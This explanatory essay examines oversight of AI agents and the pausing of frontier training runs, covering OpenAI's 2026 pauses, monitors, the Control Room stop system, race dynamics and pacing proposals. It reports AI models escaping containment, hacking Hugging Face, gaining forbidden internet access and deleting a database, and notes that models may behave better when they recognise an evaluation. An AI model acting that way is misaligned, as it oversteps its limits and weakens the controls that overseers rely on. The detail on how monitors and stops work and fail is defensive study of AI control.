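Ranking fails when the software puts a dangerous action in the harmless group, so someone should also check a random sample of that group. If 2% of its actions are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. A reviewer who recognises only 60% of errors would need to check about 250 actions for the same chance of finding one. Sampling can reveal a recurring fault but will miss most individual mistakes, so it suits actions that the shop can still reverse.

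Reviewers also do better when they judge a case before seeing the machine's answer. In one experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants judged each pair of faces first and saw the AI's advice only if it disagreed. When that advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer about 84% of the time, although their overall accuracy was not significantly better than with the usual arrangement. A reviewer overseeing an AI agent also needs a record that the agent didn't write. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that logs what an agent does and traces where each file's contents came from. When the monitor could block actions by itself, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

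A second AI can check the cases that people have no time for, if it makes different mistakes from the agent. If the engineer catches 60% of the agent's errors and an AI checker catches 60% of those she misses, together they catch 84%. But if the checker is a copy of the agent, or relies on the agent's summary, it may miss the same errors she does and add almost nothing. It could even make her less careful, if she assumes that whatever passed the checker is safe.

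*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI to keep up their skills, and auditing their decisions afterwards. It also recommends that nobody give an approval they would benefit from. At the shop, that would rule out the sales manager whose bonus depends on today's orders as a reviewer.

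## Can an AI developer stop a training run for long enough to review it?

Developers train frontier models, the most advanced AI models, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. A large run can have thousands of attempts under way at once, so no team of reviewers could read them all. Software has to do most of the monitoring, and people examine the run when the software raises an alarm. They can review it properly only if they can stop the run quickly and the developer can afford to leave it stopped while they work.

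### What a checkpoint saves

A developer can stop a training run and later resume it from the latest checkpoint. The training program saves checkpoints regularly, and each one contains the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the state of the program that adjusts them, and a record of how far the run has got. Large runs need checkpoints anyway because they often break down. Meta counted 466 interruptions, mostly caused by faulty hardware, in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Its computers still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training.

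Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, or $50,000 an hour, and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. Stopping at a random moment loses 15 minutes of work on average, worth $12,500. It also interrupts half-finished attempts, which the program can discard and restart.

Keeping a run stopped costs far more than stopping it. If the chips stand idle for two weeks, the developer wastes $16.8 million. If it finds other useful work for 80% of them, the waste falls to about $3.4 million. Releasing the model late may cost more than the idle chips. If the finished model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, a two-week delay postpones $70 million of revenue, and some customers may go to a competitor.

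A pause that covers internal use also takes away tools that researchers work with. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was using more than $600 of AI output a day, at the prices outside customers pay. The figure for the top tenth of users was more than $7,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures don't measure what a pause would cost OpenAI, but they give some idea of how much ordinary research would stop without the models.

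### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed them one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

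On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level.

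The pause stopped only part of the company's work. Some Astra training already met the new security standard, and safety research had priority in moving to the more secure systems. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while staff tested their safeguards on smaller runs. These tests kept some chips and researchers busy and let the company learn while it waited. OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures.

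OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which look through the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this costs about 20% of the inference compute it monitors. (Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its weights.)

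If half of the $50,000 an hour in the earlier example is spent on inference, monitoring adds $5,000 an hour, or $10.8 million over a 90-day run. That is less than the cost of two weeks of idle chips, but the developer pays it even if nothing goes wrong.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

When the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

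OpenAI's rule reverses the usual default, in which engineers leave an expensive job running until somebody shows that it is doing harm. Under the rule, an unclear alarm is enough to stop the job, and anyone who wants to continue has to prove that it is not doing harm.

Suppose a developer gets 100 such alarms a year, of which five are real. Within half an hour, staff can prove that 60 are false and recognise three of the real ones. That leaves 37 unclear alarms, two of them real. The usual default lets all 37 jobs continue, including the two doing harm, while the reversed default pauses them all. If each alarm takes six hours to resolve and a pause costs $50,000 an hour, the 35 needless pauses cost $10.5 million. That is worth paying if a missed breach does more than about $5 million of damage on average.

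The rule also lets reviewers who run out of time admit that they don't know, which stops the run, whereas hurried people in other settings tend to approve an automated system's recommendation. But how well this works depends heavily on what reviewers count as conclusive late at night, especially as one of the three teams may be responsible for the run.

The half hour is also long compared with how fast an AI agent can act, since one deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging the activity, so it could meet both targets and still let a job run for an hour after the activity was flagged.

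### The stop that failed on 20 September

On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model gained internet access that it was not supposed to have. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours until someone stopped it by hand.

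Detection therefore easily met the August target. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run should have ended about two hours earlier than it did. Acknowledging an alert shows only that someone has seen it, and a person who expects an automatic shutdown may not check that it happened. A better procedure would keep paging staff until a separate system confirmed that the model had stopped producing output. The failure came only a month after OpenAI announced the results of its August review, so two weeks of hardening had not made the emergency stop reliable.

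OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was its second pause in three months. The company planned to resume after confirming that its fixes worked and completing more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

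On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its top models, and that frontier training now runs without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI did not bring back the model involved. It planned a new training run with additional alignment work, meaning work to make the model behave as intended. A checkpoint, or saved copy of a model, preserves its unwanted behaviour along with its skills. If a model has learned to get around restrictions, pausing it for a fortnight and reloading it will not remove that behaviour.

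The developer could go back to a checkpoint from before the problem arose, but only if it can tell when that was. In the example, throwing away 20 days of training would cost $24 million, more than leaving the chips idle for two weeks. That gives the developer a strong incentive to conclude that the latest checkpoint is fine.

### How Control Room cuts off a job

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name for stopping research jobs, which OpenAI announced on 9 November, according to its *Safety* page. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Each job has an identifying number. To stop a job, a monitor sends its number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't.

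An AI agent needs new output from the model for every step, so refusing that output stops the agent. Output stops within 35 seconds of the decision. The delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permission checks so that the software doesn't have to check with Control Room every time. A job that has just lost its permission can continue until the cached result expires. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

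The table applies this to the September incident, with times in minutes. The middle column assumes that someone had ordered a stop when they acknowledged the alert, and the last column assumes that staff had used their full half hour.

| Stage | What happened | With Control Room and a prompt decision | With Control Room and a 30-minute decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | up to 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Decide | 3, to acknowledge | 3 | 30 |
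| Stop | about 150 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | about 168 | about 19 | about 46 |

People may have used some of the 150 minutes to decide what to do after the shutdown failed. Either way, Control Room shortens only the last stage. Cutting that stage from 35 seconds to zero would now save little time in an incident like this one, whereas better detectors or faster decisions could save many minutes.

At OpenAI, some alarms stop a training run without waiting for a human decision. Frontier training now runs offline, so a model in training has no legitimate reason to be on the internet. If monitoring detects that one has gained access, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). People still oversee the run, but after it has stopped, when they can take as long as they need.

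If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. A failure of Control Room should therefore end a run, unlike the failure of the stop mechanism in September, which left the run going. 凤凰网 reports that the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and is spreading to others.

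Failing closed is reasonable here because a paused training run is a much better safe state than a robotaxi stopped at a dark junction. The paused run doesn't block traffic, and its checkpoint can stay on disk for months. The drawback is that one fault stops every run that depends on the system. With ten runs like the one in the example, each hour of downtime would waste $500,000, and if outages were frequent, researchers would soon ask for a way to bypass the system. Such an outage would do more harm to customers using a released model, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking those models offline.

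A program that an agent has already launched may keep running after the agent's output is cut off, so the sandbox around the job also has to be able to shut that program down.

### What should a restart require?

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, which aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", partly because each more capable model can behave in new ways.

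Like the 30-minute rule, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but it gives them days or weeks to assemble the proof. A developer can write much of the case before a run begins, including how its monitors work and who can stop the job. After an alarm, reviewers then have to examine only what the incident has called into question, so the chips are idle for less time.

After the September failure, a convincing case would at least need to show that the emergency stop works. Staff can test this fairly easily by triggering the stop on purpose. They would need many tests, because a stop that fails one time in four would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. Ruling out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 59 successes in a row, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 299. Staff could do most of these tests on small jobs or just after a checkpoint, when little work would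 be lost, but they would also need some on full-sized runs, where the load on the system is heavier.

Tests of the model itself are harder to interpret than tests of the stop mechanism. Some models can recognise an evaluation, which a stop mechanism cannot do, and may behave better during it. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence about a model that has just broken a rule than about a stop mechanism.

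OpenAI has since added reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and protection against misuse after release. These reviews cost less than stopping a run because by then the chips can be used for other work, and only the release has to wait. But the July and September incidents both involved models still in research or testing, so a review before staff use would have come too late to prevent either.

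### Who can order the restart?

Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), even in the middle of a run. It also promised to pause scaling if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. Scheduled reviews cost less than sudden ones because managers can line up other work for the chips. Scheduled tests can also catch a growing ability before anything goes wrong, but they miss whatever happens between them, so a developer needs alarms as well.

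In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might call for a pause. This claim is hard to accept in full because TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. A promise that the developer can rewrite is also least dependable when a pause would be most expensive.

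At OpenAI, who can restart paused work depends on what was paused. In July, OpenAI described a monitor that can pause a long-running agent session and alert the user, who may let it continue after reviewing it. That is sensible when one person's coding job has set off a false alarm. It is less suitable for a frontier training run, because the people who know most about the run have often spent months on it and want to see it finished.

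OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that governed the August pause, assigns the larger decisions to senior managers. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. If restarts follow the same process, the executives who make the final decision are also accountable for the missed release. The September conditions gave them plenty of discretion, because OpenAI itself decided when its fixes were valid and when it had done enough testing.

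The safety staff who supply the evidence also depend on those executives. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing severe risks. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom the company later dismissed, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. All three have a personal stake, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. Still, the 30-minute rule depends on employees being willing to stop a costly run on an unproven suspicion, and they are less likely to do so if they fear for their jobs.

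Outside reviewers could help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They can publish their findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An assessor who had watched the emergency stop fail would be a useful check on a hasty restart only if OpenAI had to wait for the assessor's findings first.

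## What happens when a rival does not wait?

When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, its competitors were free to continue training. Nobody can stop all AI developers at once, the way a stock exchange can stop all its traders. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several leading AI companies had signed a statement in July about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

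### Why both sides hurry

Suppose two developers, or two governments, each choose between waiting for a safety review and hurrying ahead. The table shows how good each outcome is for the side making the choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Hurry | 4 | 1 |

Each side does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival hurries. Both sides therefore hurry and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

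Someone who wants both sides to wait can try to change two of these numbers: what a side gets when it waits and its rival doesn't, and what a side gains by hurrying while its rival waits.

| Late party gets | Hurrying alone gets | Best reply to a rival that waits | Best reply to a rival that hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Hurry | Hurry |
| 2 | 4 | Hurry | Wait |
| 0 | 2 | Wait | Hurry |
| 2 | 2 | Wait | Wait |

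If the late party gets 2, it no longer has to race out of fear, but each side still gains by hurrying when it expects the other to wait. If instead hurrying alone earns only 2, neither side gains by hurrying while the other waits, but each still has to trust the other to wait. In that case, if the rival waits with probability p, waiting earns 3p on average and hurrying earns 1 + p, so waiting is better only if p is above 50%. A false rumour that the rival has started could then lead both sides to hurry. Waiting is better whatever the rival does only if both numbers change. A design therefore has to protect the late party and remove the advantage of going first, as submarines largely did for nuclear powers.

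People who disagree about the dangers of AI may disagree about which of these games they are in. A government that expects a hurried system to escape its makers' control would rate hurrying alone well below 3, and would only need to be sure its rival thought the same.

### How much ground does a pause lose?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If a rival keeps up that pace for t months while a developer stands still, the rival's model improves by a factor of

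2^(t/3.6)

If one developer pauses for two weeks and its rival does not, the length of task the rival's models can manage grows by about 9%. Over a six-month pause, it grows by a factor of about 3.2. If both developers start with models that can manage a 20-hour task, the rival's can manage a task of about 22 hours after two weeks and about 63 hours after six months.

The doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. That would put the six-month factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. The task lengths themselves are much less certain.

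But the lead that a developer loses by pausing may well be smaller than this. METR's trend rests largely on software tasks whose answers a computer can check, which suit reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to verify. A model that can do tasks three times as long also doesn't give a rival three times the revenue or military power. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) objects that people who talk of "leading in AI" seldom specify which capabilities they mean, how large the lead is or how long it will last, and that they neglect energy, manufacturing and the ability to put models to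 use.

While a training run is paused, the developer's researchers can keep looking for better training methods, so they start from a better position when the run resumes. The rival may also slow down, because it has been learning from the leader. Chinese companies distil American models, which means they train their own models on the stronger models' output. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would leave China with weaker models to distil or steal.

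But AI now helps to build AI, and Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that this may have doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic. If a rival's progress doubled in speed during someone else's pause, the rival would gain 19% in two weeks and a factor of ten in six months. A two-week pause is therefore acceptable on almost any assumption, and the dispute is about longer ones.

### Spending a lead

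A developer that is ahead can wait until its nearest rival catches up. If it leads one rival by two months and another by eight, it can spend two months on safety work, or eight if the closer rival agrees to wait too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers used the time for alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him now and researchers would have had nothing useful to study.

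In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short, because he expects that making the risk very small will take many years. He says the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks fail, he would have the country resume as slowly as it could without losing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

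Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so neither can show that his timetable is right. But Lifland's arithmetic is hard to dispute, since a developer that is months ahead can't wait years and keep its lead. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) adds that stopping and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder. A developer that had used up its whole lead would restart under more pressure than when it stopped, and it would need to have learned a good deal to make up for that.

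A company also has to get a lead before it can use it to slow down. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do the most to move the industry towards safer practices when it is ahead, and says it has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this trade-off is a bad one if the leaders' practices are still inadequate, as he believes they are. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for a slowdown was ahead at the time. This doesn't make Amodei wrong, since only the leader has a lead to give up, but it gives his competitors a reason to suspect that he wants to lock in the current ranking.

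### A limit that rivals can check

If both sides stop together, neither falls behind, and each gets 3 instead of 1. But either could still get 4 by hurrying in secret. Suppose an auditor catches secret work with probability d, early enough for the honest side to start hurrying too, which leaves both with 1. A cheat then gets 4 − 3d on average, which is less than the 3 it would get by stopping if d is above a third. The honest side will want d to be much higher than that, because it gets 0 whenever the auditor misses secret work.

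An auditor also needs something to measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that actually came next. A model that gives each correct fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a better model has a lower loss. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits and to cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor models has reached an agreed milestone.

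Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, and much recent progress has come after that point in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. A limit on loss would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, then move faster once allowed to cross the limit.

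The historical record supports Kaplan's objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on loss set just beyond GPT-4's level would have let OpenAI make nearly all the progress of those years. Mowshowitz adds that different companies' figures are not directly comparable, because the companies split text into fragments differently and train on different data.

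Pretraining loss has also become harder to predict. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Developers who set a limit 0.08 below the current level would have expected to reach it in more than three and a half years at the old rate, but would reach it in about six months at the new one. Some of this change may be due to OpenAI testing its models on a small amount of text.

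A cap on the computing power used in each training run would miss much of the progress that comes from better algorithms. Kaplan writes that these have contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would therefore restrict how companies use all their chips, including those running experiments. Each company would log every job, classify it as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research. They estimate that if this share were capped at 15% from January 2027, AI research would accelerate out of control a year later than it otherwise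 would, but they say this is probably not enough to prevent a disaster. The company could use the rest of its chips to serve customers or do safety research, so the delay would be much cheaper than a full stop.

A company under such a cap would be tempted to relabel capabilities research as other work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities research, because a needless restriction does less harm than a loophole. A company could also hide chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede in supplements to the proposal that basic audits would not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger ones could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company with a 15% cap could use 21%, two fifths more than allowed.

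Competition also makes companies reluctant to show outsiders what they are doing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. That may be enough for a joint limit, because rivals need to know only whether a company has kept to the limit, not how its models work. But they would have to trust the auditor, and a foreign government might not trust an American one.

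### What if one company breaks ranks?

Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to establish that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

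The clause could discourage a rival from going first, because a company that expects OpenAI to follow quickly would expect to get 1 instead of 4. But it deters the rival only if the rival cares about losing that advantage and OpenAI responds in time. If the rival doesn't care, the clause only gives OpenAI permission to join in. The condition about overall risk is also less strict than it sounds. Once one dangerous system is available, each company in turn could argue that its own adds little risk. The clause also does not cover a rival that trains a dangerous system in secret and never releases it.

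### Is it legal to slow down together?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies. According to Huamani, they claim that the exchange was an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

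As the subscribers read the law, each company may wait alone, which earns it 0 in the payoff table if the others hurry, but the companies may not make the agreement that would earn them 3 each. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

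Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Many suspect the companies of moat-digging, which means keeping new competitors out. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

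Companies may be able to cooperate a good deal without an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says in advance whether the department intends to challenge a plan. That might be enough for a shared testing standard, but it looks less promising for an agreement to delay the release of better models. One of the experts cites a 1978 case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings unsafe, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right.

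Legislation would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a legal speed limit are not making an agreement with each other. Amodei now proposes such a limit, to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. So far there is a White House accord, which six companies signed in September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

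### Threatening to sabotage the rival

An American law wouldn't bind China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes to remove the advantage of going first by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, beginning with covert tampering and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The three argue that the major powers can already do this, so each has a reason to hold back.

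The threat doesn't need to be very reliable. If sabotage works with probability s and leaves the hurrying side with nothing, hurrying alone earns an average of 4 × (1 − s), which falls below 3 once s passes 25%. Suppose successful sabotage also gives the side that waited its 3. At s = 50%, that side would average 1.5 against a rival that hurries, more than the 1 it would get by joining the race.

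That leaves out the risk of war. If a war would lower the saboteur's payoff by 20 on the same scale, even a 2.5% chance of starting one cancels the advantage over racing. Leaders who know this may doubt that their rivals would carry out the threat.

Critics of MAIM have focused on whether states could tell when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a government could miss a decisive project or attack a harmless one. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that the proposal gives states a red line they could recognise in time. Defenders can answer that large data centres are visible from space and that information leaks from companies. But Kaplan's point about algorithms strengthens the critics' case, because a better training method wouldn't show up in satellite images.

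The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also limited because submarines let leaders wait, whereas sabotage works only while the rival's project is vulnerable. A government with an ambiguous report about a secret training run would have to act before the rival finished the model or moved it to a protected site, under much the same pressure as a leader deciding whether to launch on warning. MAIM might discourage a race, but it would not give people more time to judge an alarm.

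### Can a country afford to come second?

A closer counterpart to a secure retaliatory force would be anything that lets a country fall behind temporarily without leaving it defenseless against its rival. The best candidate is resilience to cyberattacks and engineered diseases, because a more capable model could do great damage with either, even without an army. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

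Cyber resilience means repairing software flaws quickly, keeping backups that an intruder with stolen passwords can't reach, and making sure hospitals and power stations can run without the internet. A country facing a new disease needs early detection, then masks and clean indoor air to slow the spread while laboratories make a vaccine. A Western country first authorised a Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Health agencies have since set a target of 100 days, but even then masks and clean air would have to slow the spread for more than three months.

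Resilience only has to make coming second better than racing. In the payoff table, the late party gets 0 and two racing sides get 1 each, so waiting becomes the better reply to a rival that hurries once the late party can count on more than 1. A country can also share many of these protections safely. Publishing a software repair, for example, makes its rival safer too and gives that rival no reason to feel threatened, unlike building a missile defence.

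But the same measures make a race less dangerous for everyone. Suppose they raise the payoff for the side that falls behind from 0 to 2, and the payoff for each side when both hurry from 1 to 2.5. Hurrying is then still the better response to a rival that hurries. Resilience encourages waiting only if it helps the side that falls behind more than it helps two sides that are racing, and I know of no measurement of that difference.

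Resilience also doesn't give a country a way to retaliate, so a country that relied on it would still need its armed forces to deter an ordinary attack. Its nuclear submarines would serve that purpose as long as a rival's AI couldn't find them or cut their communications. Neither resilience nor deterrence would keep a developer from losing customers if it released its model six months late.

Protecting the late party can weaken an agreement to wait. The audit discouraged cheating because the honest side would start racing as soon as it discovered the secret work. If that side gets 2 by waiting and only 1 by racing, it will probably keep waiting, and a cheat who foresees this can still expect to get 4. Someone else then has to take away that gain to deter cheating. Within one country, a regulator could bar the cheat from selling the model. The United States and China have no such regulator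 over them both, and the nearest substitutes are export controls on chips and closing markets.

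## Which harms from advanced AI does delay not prevent?

Waiting would not prevent every harm, even if a developer had no rivals and could wait as long as it liked while losing almost nothing. Some actions are irreversible as soon as they happen, and some problems come to light only when it is too late to reverse them. An organisation can also use up the time it has gained, and sometimes the waiting itself hurts people.

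### Secrets that nobody can take back

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a routine update to its programming tool, Claude Code, that accidentally included a file exposing the tool's source code. The leak contained about 1,900 files and more than 500,000 lines, according to TechRound (2026). A security researcher pointed it out publicly that day, and within hours people had copied the code across the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic sent more than 8,000 copyright requests to remove copies, but people could still find the code online, according to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026). One surviving copy is enough to start the spread again, and even if each request had a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all 8,000 would succeed is about one in 3,000.

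The harm in that case was probably mostly commercial. Leaked model weights could do much more damage, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time "irreversibly leaked". Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers also lose control of weights they publish on purpose. In a pilot test described in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal from West Point, almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing a terrorist attack, despite the models' guardrails. A developer can tighten those guardrails the next day if the model runs only on its own servers. But users can probably remove them from any model whose weights are public, so the article warns that releasing the weights could be "catastrophically irreversible".

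*L3M* (2026), a design for running AI agents, relies on narrower permissions for actions it can't undo, such as publishing code or fetching a web page. The agent may contact only the sites listed in its permission.

Some disclosures are easier to repair than others. According to Lex (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident July 21 2026*, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, which are passwords that programs use. The owner of a stolen password can change it so that the old one no longer works, but has no similar way to make a stolen dataset useless. Instructions for making a dangerous virus can't be made secret again either, and any deaths that result from their release can't be reversed.

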